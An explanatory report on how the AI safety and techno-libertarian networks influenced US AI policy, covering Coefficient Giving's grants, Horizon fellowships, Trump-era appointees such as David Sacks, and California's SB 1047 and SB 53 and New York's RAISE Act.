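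Andreessen's essay claims that "AI alignment" is a term for worries about hate speech and misinformation. Safety researchers normally use it to mean the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend, and the e/acc founders use it the same way when they say they support alignment work. Andreessen's definition lets him present researchers on bias and researchers on extinction risk, who often disagree, as one movement of censors.

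### Stated reasons and motives

Published texts are good evidence of what people were willing to say in public, and when. They reveal changes of position, such as Altman's on licensing, and can show that a popular accusation is false. For instance, the pause letter did not call for a ban on AI research.

Texts are much better evidence of what someone argues than of why they believe it. Andreessen would profit from the policies he recommends, but he may also sincerely believe in them. A researcher whose salary comes from a foundation worried about extinction may be just as sincere. Friendship and dislike can also influence people's views. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Jezos recalls that the founders of e/acc got to know one another by "ripping on EAs and AI safety". The thermodynamic argument appeared in public only after that.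 It may still be what convinced them, but readers can't tell that from the argument itself.

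## Grants, investments and staff placements

The safety and techno-libertarian networks have very different means of acting on their arguments, and grant databases, company records, ethics filings and staff lists cover them unevenly. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has published its grants for years, and private foundations in the United States must list their grant recipients on their tax returns. A venture capital firm can give to a think tank without disclosing it. Senior government appointees must disclose their investments, and the investors who took such posts under Trump come mostly from the techno-libertarian side. American disclosure law is therefore part of the reason that public records show mainly grants for the safety network and mainly officials for the techno-libertarian one.

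### Coefficient Giving's AI grants

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its spending on AI safety is on course to grow about sixfold in two years. The totals below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI column covers technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training new people).

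| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years, and they want organisations to grow before a possible wave of new donors arrives. They have also made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after a first conversation.

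The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

These grants pay for research and data, not lobbying. Coefficient Giving gives no comparable total for AI policy. Individual policy grants are probably much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026, gave a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year. The billion dollars is not a fund for lobbying Washington, but research can inform policy. For example, a regulator who wants to set a compute threshold needs estimates of how much compute developers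 use, which Epoch produces.

The funder recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that grew out of progress studies, a movement from which some techno-libertarians also drew ideas. His hiring is one of several links between the two camps in the staffing records.

### What $30 million bought at OpenAI

The safety network's best-known grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to it over three years, and Holden Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how an important laboratory behaved. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, since OpenAI had other donors.

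It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

This grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, so it is much stronger evidence of influence than a donation to a university would be. But the results were poor by the funder's own standards. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. The Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021. Critics of EA cite the grant as proof that the movement helped build the industry it warns about, and they have a good case.

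### How a Horizon fellowship works

Open Philanthropy also paid for people who could advise the government. In 2019 it gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services. Remco Zwetsloot, an early staff member who helped with recruiting, noticed that people who understood AI rarely had policy experience, which made them risky to hire. There were few programmes to train them.

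Zwetsloot therefore started one. As Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Open Philanthropy incubated the project and put almost $3 million into its 2022 class, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service then became a separate nonprofit. A fellowship goes through these steps:

1. **Selection.** Horizon looks for people with expertise in AI, biotechnology or a similar field who would accept a public-sector salary in the long run. It says it does not screen them for ideology.
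2. **Training.** Fellows spend about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, learning how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers.
3. **Matching.** Fellows and possible hosts interview each other. A placement goes ahead only if both want it.
4. **Placement.** The fellow works full time for a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Horizon provides the money and the host sets the work.
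5. **Afterwards.** Horizon helps fellows find permanent jobs, ideally in government.

In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. The host gets a specialist for free, which strongly appeals to congressional offices with small budgets. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, traces the legal basis to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover such salaries.

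Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Its fellows had worked on subjects as varied as Russian biotechnology and auditing AI tools for equity. One helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests.

Horizon's donors are also more varied than critics suggest. They include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, named after Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Peter Thiel. But the largest by far is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year.

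A funder can have an effect this way without instructing anyone. If it pays for more people who know about AI and engineered pathogens, more offices will have someone who raises those subjects. That is a legitimate aim for a charity, and Horizon describes its purpose in much the same terms. A rule against telling fellows what to think would not prevent this kind of influence.

### What Politico reported, and the replies

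The fellowships became a public controversy on 13 October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. He wrote that the fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI rules and had close ties to a network that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks.

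The fellows' placements made the story hard to dismiss. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main partners on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. According to Lazzaro, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the committees that would help write AI rules.

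Critics thought that the fellows would distract Congress from present harms and that the rules the fellows favoured would help large AI companies. On the second point, Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies with vast resources and leave smaller ones alone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage. Zwetsloot responded to the charge of bias by saying that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start.

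Bordelon's reporting shows that the fellows had access and that the funder had an unusual number of opportunities to be heard, but not that any senator acted differently as a result. The outcome of Schumer's project is a reason not to assume that one did. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and left most questions of regulation to committees. It discussed long-term risks but did not call for licences. Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law either, so if the fellows were supposed to secure binding rules on frontier developers, they did not succeed.

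Lazzaro's description of the operation as covert also seems exaggerated, since Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on ordinary lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, about 26 times Horizon's first-year budget.

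A later case comes closer to linking a fellow with a particular bill. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow and, during the fellow's time there, had worked with Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such arrangements a conflict of interest.

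The timing fits, and many safety advocates want tight chip controls. But Banks was a China hawk long before the fellow arrived, and a senator with those views might well seek out a chip expert. Congress dropped the measure from the final defence bill that December.

By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls and about EA itself. Some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. Still, many receive job offers from their hosts, so a placement can have effects long after the grant ends.

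### RAND and Biden's AI order

Matheny links the safety network's money more directly to a government decision. After leaving CSET, he worked in Joe Biden's White House and in 2022 became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped write Biden's executive order on AI.

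The order, issued on 30 October 2023, required companies to report their largest training runs. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the next week. RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed to the order and said that it exists to share expertise with policymakers.

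This is better evidence than a staff list because it includes a specific document and insiders' statements that they worked on it. Matheny had some reason to flatter his staff, but RAND said much the same in public.

Whether the grants made the difference is less certain. Biden's officials knew Matheny as a recent colleague and would probably have listened to him anyway. RAND also works regularly for federal agencies, which ask it to analyze subjects that already concern them. The order ran to more than a hundred pages, many of them on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which were never priorities for Open Philanthropy. The grants may have given RAND more AI researchers when the White House needed them, but saying that Open Philanthropy bought the order would exaggerate its influence. The reporting requirement lasted only until Trump revoked it.

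### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Anthropic's links to EA include the marriage of Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky, who joined the company's staff in 2025, but are clearest in its early funding. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk, led its first investment round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. A year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold those shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

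EA-linked investors were therefore crucial at the beginning, but they matter much less as shareholders now because Amazon, Google and others have since invested many billions.

People with ties to the movement also had a role in Anthropic's unusual governance. In 2023 the company announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares but gain the power to choose most of the board. The first five trustees included Matheny; Zach Robinson, who soon afterwards took charge of the Centre for Effective Altruism; and Neil Buddy Shah, a former senior manager at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Matheny left that December to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work.

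The Amodeis still reject the effective altruist label, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that it struck her as a rather outdated term. Their denials and the records can both be accurate, because a person may share a movement's friends, donors and worries without wanting to join it. Since FTX collapsed, Anthropic has also had an obvious commercial reason to keep its distance. But its critics are right that nobody could explain the company's first two years without mentioning EA.

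MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reports that David Sacks drew attention that March to Biden administration AI officials who had gone to work for Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute, joined the company in 2025, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology at the National Security Council and had once worked at CSET. These moves show that Anthropic and Biden's officials had similar views, but they are poor evidence that the company directed Biden's policy, because the officials took the jobs afterwards.

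Money may soon flow in the other direction. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees intend to donate shares. If even part of this goes to AI safety, organisations that criticise frontier developers could come to depend on money tied to the success of one of them.

### Andreessen Horowitz in Washington

Andreessen Horowitz has a direct financial interest in AI rules. Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) counts well over 100 AI companies in the firm's portfolio, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and estimates that 40% of the firm's new capital in 2026 went to AI. The Revolving Door Project is a left-wing watchdog, and the tracker is hostile to its subjects, as its title suggests. The group also has little sympathy for effective altruists; Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, who attacked EA in The New Republic, works there.

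The firm's access to Trump began before the inauguration. Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, helping choose officials. Sriram Krishnan, until then a general partner at the firm, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee and a managing partner, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

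The firm also has its own policy staff under Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist. The Revolving Door Project relays a former White House official's claim that McCune can veto any AI proposal. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and former officials often hold grudges. Bloomberg's report that the firm influenced the wording of Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws is more specific and easier to believe.

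### David Sacks in office

David Sacks became known at PayPal, where he worked with Thiel and Musk. He then founded Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and set up Craft Ventures, an investment firm, in 2017. He was politically flexible and had given money to Hillary Clinton and Gavin Newsom. In June 2024 he hosted a lucrative fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco, and that December Trump named him the White House's AI and crypto "czar".

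A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites reports that Trump's team scaled back Sacks's role because he would not leave his firm, Craft, or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley, "staying on the cutting edge".

He could do this as a "special government employee", a status that lets outside experts advise the government for up to 130 days a year under looser ethics rules. He took no salary. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so he also needed waivers. The Lever obtained the crypto waiver, in which the White House counsel waived "any conflict of interest" on general matters concerning digital assets. A second waiver covered AI.

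*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. Yet Michigan Public (2025), carrying an NPR report, found that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Craft's holdings include the weapons maker Anduril and the coding company Replit, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

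White House lawyers judged Sacks's remaining financial interests "not so substantial" as to affect his work, according to waivers quoted in the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that they were "sham" waivers that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks denied any conflict and said that government service had cost him money.

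Both could be true, in a sense. He gave up some large gains by selling early, but a man with hundreds of AI investments will generally benefit from policies that make AI companies more valuable, whether or not that is his aim. His filings prove the financial interest, but they can't show whether it changed his advice, since he had argued for light regulation before he took the job.

Sacks's opponents also accused him of staying too long. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a letter in which lawmakers asked how many days he had served. By the Revolving Door Project's count, 165 business days had passed by then, and another 127 passed before he left. These totals alone don't show that he exceeded the limit, because a year has about 250 working days, and someone who worked half of them would serve about 125 and stay just within it. But Sacks kept his own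 count, and nobody has clear power to remove an adviser who exceeds the limit.

He stepped down on 26 March 2026, just after the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), along with Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. The council has no power to make rules. Its members are volunteers from outside government, and Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, notes that almost all of the first 13 were current or former heads of technology companies. Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Oracle's Larry Ellison are among them.

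Sacks still seems to have had influence with Trump. In May 2026 he, Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have regulated frontier models, and Trump later issued a weaker one. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI.

### Other appointees from the same circle

Sacks was one of several officials with backgrounds in venture capital or Thiel's companies:

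| Official | Earlier tie | Post in Trump's second term |
|---|---|---|
| J. D. Vance | Worked at Mithril Capital, which Thiel co-founded | Vice president |
| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff at Thiel Capital; executive at Scale AI | Director of the White House science office |
| Sriram Krishnan | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House adviser on AI |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Head of the Office of Personnel Management |
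| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Palantir's chief executive | Under secretary of state for economic affairs |
| Emil Michael | Uber executive and technology investor | Under secretary of defense for research |

Such a table can mislead, because a job at Thiel Capital a decade ago doesn't make someone Thiel's agent. Kratsios also served in Trump's first administration and has more government experience than most of the others. The posts do show that people from a small professional world had authority over AI policy at the same time. Sacks and Kratsios influenced that policy by writing much of the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

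Sriram Krishnan's departure shows how quickly people move between government and investment. Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported in June that he would leave at the end of the month, but gave no reason. Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026) reported that he planned to start an outside institution for AI policy. Later, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cited three people who said he was raising money to invest in AI companies. Investors will presumably value his White House experience and contacts.

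### Think tanks that oppose strict rules

The techno-libertarian side also has research organisations, several of them much older than the dispute over AI. Charles Koch, the industrialist, co-founded the Cato Institute in 1977 and has long supported the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where Tyler Cowen is a leading figure. Both favour free markets and apply the same principles to AI. The Abundance Institute, a newer group, hired its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, from Koch's philanthropic network. Lonsdale founded the Cicero Institute, which promotes conservative policies in state legislatures. Facebook provided the first $4 million for the American Edge Project, which campaigns against rules it thinks would weaken American technology companies.

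These groups' spending on AI is much harder to establish than Coefficient Giving's. US charities report their income and expenses, but the public versions of their tax returns leave out most donors' names.

Their staff can enter government too. Dean Ball, a Mercatus researcher who wrote sceptically about AI regulation, joined the White House science office in April 2025 and drafted much of the AI Action Plan before leaving in August. His route looks much like the one Horizon tries to build for its fellows, except that he started at a more senior level.

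### Junior experts and senior officials

The networks have nevertheless relied on different routes into government. Since 2022 the safety network has put much of its effort into training specialists and paying for them to work under politicians, while the tech right gained offices by winning an election.

| | Horizon fellows | Investors in Trump's government |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | Horizon, largely with Moskovitz and Tuna's money in 2023 | The government, though Sacks was unpaid |
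| Who sets their work | The host office | The president and the officials themselves |
| Length of stay | One or two years, often followed by a permanent job | About 14 months for Sacks and 18 for Krishnan |
| Personal stake in AI firms | Varies; some came from AI companies | Often large, with partial sales and waivers |

A fellow can write a memo or suggest a clause, but someone else has to accept it, whereas an official like Sacks could put a draft order in front of the president. On this evidence, the techno-libertarians had more power over federal AI policy in 2025 and early 2026, even though Horizon had far more people in junior jobs. Their power was also more fragile, because an appointee depends on one president, while a legislative aide who knows how to draft a bill may be useful to several administrations.

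The contrast was less sharp under Biden, when people from the safety network also took senior posts. Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had both worked at CSET, and Paul Christiano, an Anthropic trustee with close ties to EA, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

The hardest problem in measuring influence through either route is that politicians choose people who already agree with them. Trump picked Sacks because he wanted light regulation, and a senator who asks for an AI fellow is already interested in AI. A researcher could separate a fellow's effect from the host's interest by comparing offices that received a fellow with offices that applied but could not find a match. Horizon presumably knows which offices went unmatched. A senior official's effect would be easier to measure with the drafts the president rejected, but those usually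 stay secret for years.

In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar and head of a White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, came from neither Thiel's circle nor Andreessen's firm, a break from the pattern of Trump's earlier choices.

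## State AI safety bills in California and New York

So far the safety network has won binding American rules on frontier developers only in the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic AI risk since September 2025, while Congress has passed none. State bills are also good evidence of who influenced the rules, because legislatures publish successive drafts, several companies wrote letters listing the clauses they wanted changed, and one legislator said whose proposals he had accepted for his bill.

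### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who has since run for Congress, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's charity, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group that began by opposing a risk-scoring algorithm in California's bail system, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The latter's statement *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) gives equal weight to the bill's safety rules and to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The safety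 network therefore helped create the bill directly, but from the start it worked with allies who had other priorities.

California's SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to check the identity of anyone who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

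A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review certificates that developers submitted each year, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Executives would sign the certificates under penalty of perjury. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. The bill was milder than the system Sam Altman had recommended to the US Senate a year earlier because it did not require a licence.

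The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024.

### Jail terms and start-ups

Serious opposition came after that vote. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" between AI safety experts and venture capitalists. Andreessen Horowitz set up stopsb1047.com, which had a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives (Transformer, *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). Y Combinator organised its own letter, which more than 140 companies signed (ITPro, *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*).

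Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In a public reply on 1 July, Wiener (2024) called this categorically false, because perjury requires knowingly lying under oath, which excludes honest mistakes. He was right about the law. Andreessen Horowitz had described the clause more accurately in an interview with its partner Anjney Midha, saying that a developer who misrepresented a model's abilities to the new agency could go to jail.

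In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also made a better argument than the one about jail. The firm conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but pointed out that executives would have to swear to how much harm a model might cause and the risk that their own precautions would fail. Because these are forecasts, an executive worried about perjury would probably have lawyers list every conceivable harm, which would tell regulators very little.

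Wiener said the $100 million threshold excluded start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even young AI companies routinely exceed it, but it cited how much money those companies had raised, while the bill counted the cost of training a single model. The firm also warned that cheaper chips would soon bring many start-ups above the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. But the bill covered a new model only if training it also cost more than $100 million, which cheaper chips would make less likely.

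The firm had a stronger argument about fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. The bill then covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at that threshold would cost about $30 million, more than most start-ups could afford. But if the price of computing halved every two years, it would cost about $7.5 million four years later. Wiener therefore overstated his case when he said the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

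Wiener complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, although Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had consulted in 2023. This suggests the firms wanted to defeat the bill more than improve it.

### Opponents outside the venture capital firms

Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases by holding developers responsible for models that others had modified. Google and OpenAI also opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks.

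The opposition from Democrats in Congress is harder to describe as part of a contest between two networks. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a letter on 7 August, which the committee's Democrats published. She supported some provisions but objected that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. AI ethics researchers had made much the same criticism of the pause letter. In his reply, Wiener (2024) disputed several of her claims and said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

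Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then came out against the bill. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's sharp attack on Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, traces how the opponents relied on one another. Pelosi cited Lofgren's group and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's letter then cited Pelosi and the other representatives. This makes it nearly impossible to tell how much any of them added to the pressure on the governor.

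The bill's supporters were also a mixed group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) found that large companies, leading researchers and politicians of both parties were each roughly split over the bill.

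### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Anthropic had a more visible effect on the bill's text than any opponent did. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the committee accepted a long list of changes. Anthropic wanted the state to require a company to have a safety plan, let the company decide what the plan contained, and punish it mainly if it lied about the plan or if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials could easily enforce the wrong ones.

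The committee amended the bill on 15 August. The table sets Anthropic's main requests against the result.

| Anthropic's request | Result in August | Others who had complained |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, though another agency took over some of its powers | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| Limit lawsuits before any harm occurs | Mostly accepted; the attorney general could still seek court orders | Andreessen Horowitz objected to the penalties |
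| Exempt cheaper fine-tuning | Accepted, with a $10 million threshold | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Drop identity checks by cloud companies | Refused | – |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours | – |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Refused | – |

Good evidence links Anthropic's proposals to the amendments. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, attributes the amendments to industry advice, and Wiener said that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals. Venture capitalists had attacked some of the same clauses and may also have influenced the changes, but Anthropic offered replacement language and promised its support. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the safety network, did more than anyone else on record to weaken that network's main bill.

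On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It put the amended text about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It also blamed the amount of opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had underrated the bill's burdens until very late.

The concessions won over few opponents. Lofgren and several colleagues had asked Newsom on 15 August to reject the bill, and four days later the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that it still had substantial problems. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16. When the amended bill returned to the Senate, nine senators voted against it, although only one had opposed the stricter version in May. The lobbying campaign may explain the increase.

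### Why Newsom vetoed it

On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill (NVCA 2024). That month Newsom said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, an argument Andreessen Horowitz also made. He vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that states should leave the issue to the federal government. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could create a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more empirical evidence.

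Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on the first two reasons. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which, like the vetoed bill, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations regardless of where people use them. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought a crude threshold acceptable for a law with lighter duties. But the most important difference between the bills was how much they required of companies, so that probably influenced his decision more than he admitted in his veto message.

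Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their employees and investors pay a great deal of income tax, and any governor would worry about losing them. Newsom also had national ambitions and had long known technology donors. Ordinary business lobbies also opposed the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". The techno-libertarians got the result they wanted, but no public document shows that their campaign changed Newsom's mind.

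### From SB 1047 to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state design better rules. Li was one of the three leaders of the resulting group. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 began in January 2025 with little more than whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and he added duties for developers in July, after the group had reported. His office presented the bill as a way to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project, a safety group.

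| Duty | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, with a duty to take reasonable care | Yes, but the company decides what it promises | Kept, weaker |
| No misleading claims about safety | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who handle serious risks | Kept, narrower |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, slower |
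| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| No release of unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing costs, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Reduced |
| Report on each new model | No | Yes | Added |
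| Regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes | Added |

SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It raised the threshold for catastrophic property damage from $500 million to $1 billion.

SB 53 closely resembles the proposal Anthropic described in July 2024. Developers must publish a safety plan, but the state doesn't dictate its contents, and enforcement mostly concerns whether developers are honest and keep their promises. The 15-day deadline also matches Anthropic's request. But the law is weaker than Anthropic's proposal because it doesn't make companies share liability if a poor safety plan contributes to a disaster.

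Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Newsom's experts had also recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so the endorsement does not make Anthropic the bill's author. The legislature left out the independent risk assessment that the experts recommended, so industry pressure is a likelier reason for the missing audits than expert advice. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, says lawmakers significantly weakened SB 53 with input from OpenAI and other technology firms.

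The final law partly matches one of OpenAI's requests. In August 2025, the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements. The law is much narrower, letting state officials accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. OpenAI's request came before this change appeared but may not have caused it, since many companies wanted to avoid duplicate rules and Wiener had his own reasons to accommodate them after one veto.

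### The RAISE Act before it reached the governor

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly who later ran for Congress, began work on a similar bill in 2024. He has a master's degree in computer science and once worked at Palantir. In his memo for the bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, he asked developers to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, disclose serious security incidents, and not fire employees who warn about risks.

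Bores shared two early drafts of the RAISE Act with the companies it would affect. He told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that some gave very substantive comments. Others, including Californian venture capital groups, declined to propose changes and later spent heavily against the bill. Wiener had made the same complaint about Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

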